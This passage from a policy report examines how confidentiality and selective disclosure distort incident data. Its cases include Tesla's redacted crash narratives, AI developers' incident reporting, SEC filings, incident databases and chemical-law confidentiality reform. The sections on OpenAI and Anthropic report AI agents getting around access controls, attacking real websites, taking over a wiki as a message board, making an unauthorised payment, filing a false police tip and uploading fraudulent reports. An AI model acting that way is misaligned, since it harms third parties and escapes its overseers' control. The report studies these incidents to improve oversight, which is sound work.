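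In the Level 2 driver assistance data, Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* found that only two of Tesla's 3,953 reports lacked the redaction notice. One had no narrative. In the other, Tesla wrote that it had filed the report by mistake and that driver assistance was not involved. Electrek concludes that Tesla publishes a narrative when it makes the company look good. One report is weak evidence for that, and Tesla may have seen nothing confidential in an administrative correction. Either way, readers cannot infer from the only readable narrative what the 3,951 redacted ones contain.

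Even if a company redacts all its narratives without reading them, the ones left visible are not a random sample. Tesla's narratives make up 85% of the Level 2 total and are hidden, so the visible ones come almost entirely from other carmakers, whose systems and customers are different. If a fifth of the visible narratives described a system failure, the true share across all carmakers could be anywhere from 3% to 88%, depending on how many of the hidden narratives also described one.

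### Matching redacted reports to local news

Since 2026, Electrek has been working out which fatal crashes Tesla's redacted reports describe. Lambert uses the city, state, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time of day, which all remain public. He converts the time from Coordinated Universal Time to local time and looks for a police-reported crash in the same city at about that time. He then checks that the vehicle and the death match and that no other crash that month fits.

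For example, one report describes a Tesla Model X that hit a motorcycle in Moraine, Ohio, in July 2025 at 00:09 universal time (8:09 p.m. local). Police had reported a fatal motorcycle crash at about 8:15 p.m., the only one in Moraine that month. Local outlets had described the other vehicle only as "a sedan".

Lambert had listed nine matches by 15 October 2026. None of the original news reports had mentioned driver assistance.

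| Place and date | Original public account | What Tesla's report added |
|---|---|---|
| Pattonsburg, Missouri, April 2025 | The car veered off an interstate | System engaged, 73 mph |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, July 2025 | The car failed to stop at a stop sign | System engaged, 4 mph |
| Moraine, Ohio, July 2025 | A sedan and a motorcycle collided | The sedan was a Tesla, system engaged, 49 mph |
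| Lake Mary, Florida, October 2025 | Troopers did not know why the car had stopped on an interstate | System engaged, 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | Another vehicle hit a car stopped on a freeway | System engaged, 0 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama, December 2025 | The car left the road and hit trees | System engaged, 55 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois, March 2026 | A turning car hit a pickup | System engaged during the turn, 24 mph |
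| Clute, Texas, May 2026 | The driver may have had a medical episode | System engaged, 104 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | The driver lost control and crossed the median | System engaged |

In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported that the investigation had found three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was engaged.

Most of the nine matches are probably correct. If an unrelated crash were equally likely at any minute of the day, it would have less than a 1% chance of falling within six minutes of the time in Tesla's report, and it would also have to involve the right kind of car and a death in the right city and month. The Vineland match is especially persuasive. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) dates the crash to 22 August. Electrek had noticed it in the news while the federal data had no report of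 it, and a matching report appeared in the next release.

The Batavia match is weaker. Tesla logged the crash at 12:54 universal time, which is 7:54 a.m. in Illinois, but police put it at about 4:19 p.m. Electrek acknowledges the discrepancy and bases the match on the city, month, model, death and left turn into a pickup. Tesla may have entered the wrong time, but outsiders can't confirm that without the narrative.

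Some details may be wrong even where the match is right. The speed of 4 mph recorded for the Buena Vista Township crash is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact that set off the Tesla's airbags, so Electrek suspects that Tesla recorded the speed at some earlier moment. The method also depends on local reporters and police covering every fatal crash. It works best in small towns and would work poorly for a minor injury in a large city. The nine cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often driver assistance is involved in deaths.

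A match also doesn't show that the system caused the crash, or even that it was still on at impact, since the reporting window covers the 30 seconds before the crash. In the Lake Mary case, phantom braking (stopping for an obstacle that isn't there) could explain why the car was stationary, but so could a medical emergency. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* raises the possibility of phantom braking and says that only Tesla's data could settle the question.

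### What the redactions protected

Electrek's investigation did not reveal which software was on in Lake Mary or how it had interpreted the road. If the redactions were meant to protect such engineering details from competitors, they worked. Journalists still linked Tesla's product to particular deaths, because the facts they needed were never confidential.

NHTSA removes personal details so that readers cannot identify the people involved, but Lambert was still able to match victims' names to individual federal reports. News outlets had already published the names, but the link to specific reports was new. More detailed public fields would make this matching easier, including for crashes whose survivors would prefer to stay anonymous.

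The robotaxi narratives also give some idea of what Tesla had been protecting. Electrek's versions describe kerbs, traffic lights and other vehicles, but contain no sensor readings, software settings or explanations of how the system made a decision. The originals were somewhat fuller. For instance, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the operator who hit the fence had increased the car's speed. That detail is useful to someone studying remote driving, but it would hardly help a rival build a better car. Tesla's narratives about customers' cars could contain more technical detail, so they may not be equally harmless.

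### Research that depends on narratives

Researchers have used crash narratives to find details that no other field recorded. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) examined 114 crash reports that companies filed with California's motor vehicle department. A field on the form identified 96 crashes in automated mode. The other 18 happened while control was passing between the system and a person, and the researchers found them only by reading the narratives. They could not analyse California's reports on disengagements (when the automation switches off) in the same way, because those had no narratives.

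Jang's much larger study used a language model to sort 2,450 ADS crashes into the categories the US government uses for police-reported crashes. It then compared the crashes of driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless vehicles' crashes, at 23% to 46% of the human share under the broader definition of driverless. Single-vehicle crashes were also less common.

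If companies had redacted the narratives, Jang could still have supported the first finding, because the structured fields record the object struck, which can identify a single-vehicle crash. But those fields do not record which way the vehicles were heading, so they cannot reliably identify a turn across another vehicle's path, and Jang could not have properly tested the second finding.

Jang does not mention redaction. The study kept fifteen crashes as unknown because their narratives were too short to code. This is better than dropping them, which would assume they resembled the rest. Tesla's secrecy probably had little effect on the results, because the comparison with human drivers ended before Tesla's robotaxi service began. The same method would work badly for Level 2 crashes, because most of their narratives are hidden.

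Researchers can still look for patterns in structured fields. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) combined 2,703 reports filed up to July 2024 and used statistical methods to group similar crashes. Structured fields also contain facts that companies leave out of their narratives, so they would still be useful if the narratives were published. Jang found that in 46% of the crashes with a named police agency, the narrative did not mention the police.

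### What full disclosure would leave unanswered

Even if every narrative were public, nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports, because NHTSA does not collect fleet sizes or total mileage. The form had a field for the crashed car's odometer reading, but that gives no information about cars that didn't crash.

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. Electrek had divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes. But paid miles exclude trips without a paying passenger, and some of the crashes happened when the car had no passengers. The count also included crashes that other drivers caused and contacts so minor that a human driver might never have reported them. The crash narratives help correct the count, but only Tesla could supply the missing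 miles.

IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, has asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage in a standard form. Waymo already publishes its mileage. Jang cites an IIHS study that found Waymo's driverless cars were involved in police-reportable crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years.

Tesla's crash reports also can't be used to calculate how often remote driving fails, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators take over. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in those reports ended in a collision, but an intervention that went well would not produce a crash report.

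NHTSA has the full reports and can demand further records, though Washington argues that Tesla's redactions compromise the agency's ability to find defects. In an investigation of Tesla's camera-based driving system, NHTSA examined how the system detects that its cameras' view has deteriorated. Tesla had reported a fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and begun developing an update to that detection system the next day. The public learned of this sequence from an investigation document NHTSA published.

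## How does selective disclosure mislead people who read incident data?

Readers of incomplete incident data have to assume something about the missing part. Many assume that the hidden incidents resemble the visible ones, or that there are none. In economic theory, readers instead assume the worst, which gives firms a reason to publish nearly everything. When readers make either of the more favorable assumptions, a firm can benefit from their mistake without writing anything false. A firm that looks hard for its own failures and publishes them can then look like the most dangerous one.

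### Why silence should give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose five companies sell AI agents that cause one, two, three, four and five serious failures per million tasks, respectively. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Customers prefer fewer failures. They know the five figures but not which company has which.

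If five companies have one, two, three, four and five failures, customers may know those numbers but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, customers expect the average of three failures from each, so the companies with one and two failures gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies have three, four or five failures, an average of four, so the company with three publishes as well. That raises the average of the remaining two to 4.5, and the company with four publishes. Only the company with five stays silent, and customers can work out its number.

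Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a disclosure law, but only if companies can prove what they disclose, because a company that could lie would claim only one failure.

### When silence works

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if customers can't tell whether a silent firm has any information. If the example included five more companies with the same range of failure rates that had never counted their failures, customers couldn't tell them apart from the companies with four and five failures, provided those two also stayed silent. The seven silent companies would average about 3.4 failures, so customers who judged them by that average would underestimate the failures of the two withholding their counts.

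Two years earlier, Robert Verrecchia had shown that unravelling also stops if disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. Suppose all five original companies know their figures, but publishing loses a company as much business as 1.25 extra failures would. If the company with three failures published, it would do as badly as if it had 4.25. Customers expect only four from a silent company, so it stays silent. This is the economic version of a trade secret claim, and it is a fair defence of some redactions, because a silent company may have a valuable secret and an average safety record.

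In both models, customers think carefully about what is missing. If customers instead take a company's absence from a database to mean that it had no failures, even the best company does better by staying silent.

| Situation | Companies that publish, by number of failures | What customers expect from a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Every company knows its figure, and publishing is free | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |
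| Half the companies have never counted | 1, 2 and 3 | About 3.4 |
| Publishing costs as much as 1.25 failures | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Customers treat silence as average | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Customers treat silence as a clean record | None | 0 |

Reporting laws affect whether readers can tell that information was withheld. Readers who see a redaction notice in NHTSA's crash data at least know that the company filed something. California publishes no such notice for its confidential AI incident reports, so readers can't distinguish a developer that had no incidents from one that reported an incident to the state.

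### Do readers assume the worst?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of the theory. One player saw a number and chose whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones, as the theory predicts. But the guessers weren't sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they repeatedly learned how their earlier guesses had turned out.

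Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake when some filmgoers fail to take missing reviews as a bad sign. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films for *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and found that withholding a film from critics before its release raised US box office revenue by 20% to 30%.

Readers of incident data have less chance to learn than the laboratory players did, because they rarely see the hidden text later. Tesla's release of 17 robotaxi narratives was an exception. Professional readers, such as insurers, may be more sceptical than filmgoers, but the surgeons who relied on MAUDE were also experts, and most did not know anything was missing.

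### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla withholds most of its crash narratives but publishes its own safety statistics. In its Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one per 702,000 miles in the United States as a whole. The national figure includes milder crashes than Tesla's does, the same mismatch Carscoops described in Tesla's submissions to European regulators.

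The mix of roads also matters. Suppose that cars crash once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, whether or not they use Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on highways, cars using Autopilot would crash once every 3.1 million miles and other cars once every 1.3 million. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

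A researcher would need crashes and miles for each software version and type of road to find out how much of Tesla's advantage comes from the software. Tesla has this data, but it publishes the overall rate, which makes its software look good, and redacts the versions and narratives that outsiders would need to check that rate. Lambert adds that some of Tesla's AI trainers told Reuters they don't trust its safety statistics, although that is only their opinion.

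Readers shouldn't treat Tesla's published crash rate as a summary of the data it withheld, because Tesla chose which calculation to publish. Withholding the detailed figures doesn't prove that they are bad. Autopilot may well reduce crashes on highways, and Tesla may fear that competitors would use the details.

### The Katy crash

Lambert also accuses Tesla of releasing details of individual crashes when they favour the company and sealing them when they don't. His main example is a crash on 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas. A Tesla Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit drove straight through the junction at the end and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that the car had been on Autopilot.

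Three days later, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted details from the car's logs on X. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph, as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

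A preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), then confirmed the facts Tesla gave. It states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

Tesla did not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026) suggests that the car may have done something unexpected and that the driver reached for the brake but hit the wrong pedal. No published evidence confirms this. If that is what happened, Tesla's statement would still be true, but a reader who thought it cleared the system would be mistaken.

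Electrek noted that the driver in the fatal crash in Clute, Texas, a month earlier may also have pressed the accelerator. Tesla redacted the narrative of that crash and has not publicly said whether he did. It is hard to see why the pedal's position would be a trade secret in Clute if it wasn't one in Katy.

Tesla had a reason to stay silent about the Clute crash whatever the logs showed. The Katy driver had publicly blamed the car, but nobody had connected driver assistance with the Clute crash, so even a favourable statement would have linked Tesla's software to that death for the first time. Tesla's silence therefore doesn't mean that the Clute data were bad for the company.

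A better test is a case where someone had accused Tesla and the data were unfavourable to the company. Electrek describes a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman. Tesla told the plaintiffs that the crash data didn't exist, but an independent researcher recovered the data, which showed that the system had detected the pedestrian. In 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible.

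Tesla released all 17 robotaxi narratives, including those in which a car driven by its system or its remote operators hit something, which is evidence against Lambert's charge. The charge has some support for customers' cars, but that support comes from a few prominent cases.

Even a few selective releases can distort what people believe. For example, a company could publish only explanations that blame the driver, and all of them could be true.

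### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, and no US law required it to publish any. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in August on the July hack.

In early September, researchers and Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, DseWiki, making more than 15,000 edits and using it as a message board. OpenAI had known for weeks but hadn't disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it hadn't done so because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

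Publishing one example of each kind of incident is reasonable for researchers who want to know what kinds of misbehaviour are possible, but readers can't tell whether each kind happened once or a hundred times. Fortune (2026) reported days later that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Public statistics from Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries and a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

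OpenAI acknowledged the problem, describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with an initial set of six cases.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. The delay can protect a victim whose systems still need repair, but the cases that most deserve outside attention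 may take the longest to appear.

OpenAI deserves credit for what it has published, including unflattering extracts from the models' recorded reasoning. In one case, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data while repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. OpenAI also disclosed that the model grading the task had not consistently marked the behaviour as wrong (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

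The published account omitted the name of the website, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for it. In another case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI said this had happened multiple times but did not give a number. A list of published cases also cannot show how many other cases employees flagged and reviewers rejected.

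The dates illustrate Dye's point. Most of the 19 incidents occurred in May or June. OpenAI added four cases in October, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. Its silence about those three in July would have been honest, but readers could not have told whether the company had checked and found nothing or had not checked.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities and fifteen for reporting serious harm to health, rights or property. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

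### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic also published incidents that it found in its own records. It scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One had uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another had attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

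Knowing how much material Anthropic searched to find these cases is useful, but readers still don't know how many incidents its scanning software missed.

Anthropic explained that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That makes the attacks look more like an accident. Anthropic then tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic published this result and the transcript, although they weaken its defence. It also judged the incidents narrow in scope because the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not hide evidence.

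Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found no model breaking out of the company's sandbox, the walled-off environment in which it runs tests. This finding is narrower than it may sound, because it covers only recent internal evaluations run with the company's sandbox tools. The monitors did find configuration errors that models had exploited, but none compromised outside systems.

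A further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The organisations affected by such incidents sometimes learned of them only months later. According to Information Age (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune (October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

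| Incident | When it happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' edits to DseWiki | From mid-May 2026 | Researchers and Reuters made it public in early September |
| Breach of the Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | June 2026 | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet by an OpenAI model | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI discovered it in September and published it in October |
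| False tip to Philadelphia police by Claude | July 2026 | Police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it |
| Attempt by an OpenAI grading model to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October 2026 | OpenAI published it within ten days |

The last row suggests that OpenAI can now publish quickly when it detects a problem quickly. Police marked the false tip as spam, so that delay probably did little harm. But an affected organisation is often best placed to judge the impact, and it can't judge it until someone tells it about the incident. A company that calls the effects minimal before then is relying mainly on its own records.

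Apart from the reports on the Hugging Face attack, outside checking has been patchy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of agent incidents. Most come from public reports, and companies shared two anonymously. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in its own cyber evaluation, separate from the 19 cases OpenAI published. OpenAI noted that two involved its model and the rest involved models from another lab. Because an outside body found the events, neither lab could choose which ones to count, but readers can infer little about relative safety from the split without knowing the number of runs for each lab's models.

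### General warnings to investors

Companies can also disclose a type of risk without disclosing the incidents in which it occurred. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study, shows how common this is. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had developed or used the AI systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. The models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

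For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

| | Type of risk disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but no Alphabet filing before or after mentioned that type of harm.

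Company filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers conclude that companies disclose risks to themselves more than harms to other people. This is roughly what securities law requires under its materiality test.

Investors may not learn about an incident even when the company has already disclosed that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When an incident involved a type of risk they had already disclosed, they left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and changed it without adding anything about that type of risk in another 44%.

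Tesla had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta, because it warns in its filings that accidents may involve its driver assistance. By this measure Tesla is one of the most open companies in the study, although it redacts almost every narrative about those accidents. A general warning is easy to write and applies equally whether there are ten crashes in a year or a thousand. It can even mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, as the SEC alleged Unisys did.

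The researchers also shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year, and about 45% of the incidents still matched an earlier warning. Overall, the warnings therefore matched real incidents about as often as they would by chance. But chance doesn't explain the gap between kinds of harm, since earlier filings had covered only 1% of the harms to society, compared with 29% in the shuffled data.

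The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies now warn about more types of risk. But the study could include only companies that file with the SEC. That excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### What AI incident databases inherit

Public databases of AI incidents depend on what companies disclose and what journalists find. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and editors review them before publication. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024. Seven submitters, one listed only as "Anonymous", accounted for 70% of the incidents. The most common sources were British and American news outlets, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times.

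Tesla, Facebook and Google had the most incidents in the database. These companies have very large numbers of users and journalists follow them closely, so readers can't tell from the ranking whether they are more dangerous or just get more attention. A similar failure at a small company in a country with few technology reporters might never be recorded.

Redaction worsens the gaps in incident data drawn from news coverage. Local news reports on the nine fatal crashes that Lambert first matched to Tesla's files did not mention driver assistance, so a volunteer looking for AI incidents would have had no reason to submit them. The Katy crash was easy to find because both the driver and Tesla had discussed the system in public. A researcher who relied on news coverage could therefore find the Katy crash, in which the driver floored the accelerator, but miss the nine whose narratives Tesla had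 redacted.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*. Because it groups news stories automatically, it can cover far more events than volunteers could. But its entries rely on a company's account when the stories do. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is based on news of OpenAI's internal investigation. The AI-generated summary describes breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but states that no agents left OpenAI's network. This may mean that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, but the summary doesn't make that clear.

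Combining databases doesn't correct for selective disclosure if they all draw on the same press coverage, because ten articles about one company announcement are still one source.

### Two equally safe firms

Suppose Firm A and Firm B each run ten million agent tasks a year, and each has 100 serious incidents. Firm A monitors its agents closely, detects 80 and publishes them all. Firm B detects 40 and publishes 10. Journalists and researchers discover one in ten of each firm's incidents, whether or not the firm has published them. A database records every incident that becomes public.

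| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Detected by the firm | 80 | 40 |
| Published by the firm | 80 | 10 |
| Found only by outsiders | 2 | 9 |
| Entries in the database | 82 | 19 |

Firm A appears more than four times as dangerous as Firm B. Even if Firm B had twice as many incidents, and still detected and published the same proportions of them, it would have only 38 entries. A customer who chose the firm with fewer entries would then choose the more dangerous one.

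A company can lower its incident count by monitoring less, which also leaves it with fewer known incidents to hide. A company that pays for better monitoring finds more incidents and gets worse headlines. This partly explains Tesla's place in the crash data, since its cars alert the company to crashes automatically. Tesla is open about the number of its crashes but secretive about their causes, so the count may make it look worse than it should, while the missing details may make it look better.

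Incidents that outsiders find can help correct the count. In the example, outsiders find ten of Firm A's incidents, eight of which the firm has already published. This suggests Firm A publishes about 80% of its incidents, so its 80 published cases imply a total of about 100. Outsiders also find ten of Firm B's incidents, but the firm has published only one of them. If Firm B publishes 10% of its incidents, its ten published cases also imply a total of 100. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals.

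The estimate works only if outsiders are equally likely to find published and unpublished incidents. That is doubtful for AI companies, because severe incidents are easier for everyone to detect and journalists often start from what a company has disclosed. Firm B's estimate also rests on a single overlapping incident, so one more match would halve it. Readers can still learn from who revealed an incident first. If outsiders keep finding serious incidents that a firm has not published, its short list of published incidents is weak evidence of safety.

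## Which rules could keep confidentiality from distorting AI incident databases?

US chemical law offers the fullest trial so far of rules against excessive secrecy. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), companies send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on the chemicals they make. Congress rewrote the Act's confidentiality section in 2016. Companies must now give reasons for most confidentiality claims when they file them, EPA must review many of the claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless EPA renews them. In 28% of the cases it had decided by April 2025, EPA had rejected every claim it reviewed.

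### Chemical secrets before 2016

Before the reform, companies could claim confidentiality with little risk of being challenged. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2009 that about 95% of companies' notices on new chemicals contained some information they claimed as confidential. EPA could dispute a claim, but it told GAO in 2005 that it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of them. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Industry Secrecy Still Hindering Protection from Toxics*, EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged.

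The withdrawals suggest that many companies would have dropped their confidentiality claims if EPA had challenged them. EPA presumably challenged the weakest claims, though, so the withdrawals don't prove that most were unjustified. NHTSA could test whether Tesla would drop its claims that entire narratives are confidential by sending them back.

### Fields that nobody can claim

An authority can decide before any report arrives that certain fields will always be public, as NHTSA did for most of its crash form. Congress made a comparable decision about chemicals in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which lets EPA release health and safety studies on any chemical on sale, even if the manufacturer wants them kept secret. If someone requests such a study under FOIA, EPA can't use Exemption 4 to refuse. The law still protects details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical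 or how much of each ingredient a mixture contains.

Companies and campaigners have argued ever since about what counts as part of a study. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), a rule on how to make claims, excludes details that nobody needs for interpreting the results, such as marketing plans and the names of laboratory staff. It is harder to decide whether to include the chemical's name. A finding that an unnamed substance damages the liver is of little use to a worker who handles dozens of substances, but a competitor may learn from the name what is in a valuable product.

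EPA had already tried publishing the chemicals' names before the reform. In *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*, Denison (2011) reported that the agency had released the names in 41 notices of substantial risk and one other study notice. Duvall and Franz (2018) objected that this policy could discourage innovation, especially at small businesses that depend on their formulas. In *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, a later post for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, Denison counted at least 23 notices of substantial risk in which EPA had approved claims to hide the name, despite the 2016 law.

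An AI law could avoid some disputes over confidentiality by listing each public field instead of exempting "safety information" in general from confidentiality. Otherwise, developers would argue that a model's version is not safety information, as manufacturers argued about the names of chemicals.

A list of public fields that includes the model's name might reveal a product the developer has not announced. TSCA handles a similar problem by not requiring a company to justify hiding a new chemical's name until the chemical first goes on sale. An authority could likewise withhold the name of an unreleased model until the model launches. It should also announce its list before developers start filing, so that none of them writes a report expecting those fields to stay secret.

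### Reasons at the time of filing

NHTSA asks companies for reasons when they file, but TSCA sets a stricter test. The company must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information and that no other federal law requires its disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause "substantial harm" to its competitive position, and to believe that others could not readily work out the information by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that all this is true.

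The Supreme Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm from FOIA in 2019, but it remains in TSCA because Congress wrote it into the statute. A legislature could write the same requirement into an AI incident reporting law. A developer could then no longer protect an incident narrative just by showing that it never publishes them.

The reverse engineering test would also suit AI. Anyone with access to a chatbot can find out how it answers a given question, so the developer would struggle to call the answer a secret. The score at which an internal monitor raises an alarm is much harder to discover. But the test achieves nothing if the authority ignores it. Denison complained that EPA had avoided mentioning reverse engineering in its reviews until a court ordered it to, and that its published decisions still didn't mention it.

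Companies can reasonably object to the paperwork of justifying confidentiality claims, particularly in the days after an incident. EPA estimated that its 2023 rule would add 2,945 hours of work across all companies in the first year and 523 hours in each later year. The whole system takes more work than that, because companies had been required to substantiate claims since 2016. A developer can avoid most of the work by claiming less text as confidential. A law could also give developers ten days after the report to supply their reasons, with the claimed text hidden in the meantime.

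The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) does not require companies to substantiate confidentiality claims for some kinds of information that are usually sensitive, such as manufacturing processes, customers' names and exact production volumes. AI incident reporting rules could sensibly make the same exemption for source code, but not for whole incident narratives, because those mix secrets with ordinary facts.

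### Review of a sample of claims

EPA must decide within 90 days on every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is on sale. It must also review at least a quarter of the other claims that require substantiation. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the outcomes for cases received between June 2016 and 1 April 2025. Each case may contain several claims.

| EPA's decision | Cases | Share of decided cases |
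|---|---|---|
| Approved all the claims it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied all the claims it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Total decided | 10,693 | 100% |

EPA had received 25,027 cases in all. It found that 6,814 needed no decision, mostly because the claims were exempt, though in 573 cases the company had withdrawn everything. About 7,400 cases were still pending. (EPA's web page gives 17,364, which can't be right given the other totals. A footnote mark seems to have run into the number.)

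The first decisions were far more favourable to companies. Denison examined 667 of them, published in December 2019, and found that EPA had approved 97.8% in whole or in part. EPA used the same sentence to explain 608 of its approvals. In one approved case, the public file contained one blank page in place of an eight-page safety data sheet.

By 2025 the share approved in whole or in part had fallen to 72%. Some of the fall may come from a change in how EPA counted cases in 2021, or from a different mix of claims. Some denials may also reflect poor paperwork rather than information that was never secret. Even so, thousands of claims failed EPA's review and would have stood without it.

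It is unclear from the figures whether the reform led companies to claim confidentiality less often, because EPA does not count submissions without claims. Denison found that companies had hidden the chemical's name in 369 of 678 notices that they were starting production, so such claims were still common in the first three years.

Sampling alone is also a weak deterrent. Suppose a developer files 40 incident reports and, without justification, claims the entire narrative in each as confidential. If the authority reviews ten and rejects all ten claims, the other 30 narratives still stay hidden. An AI law could address this by requiring a company that fails the sample to redo the confidentiality markings in all its other narratives. A random sample need not be large. By reading 200 of a company's 3,000 narratives, an authority could usually estimate the share of unjustified claims to within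 about seven percentage points.

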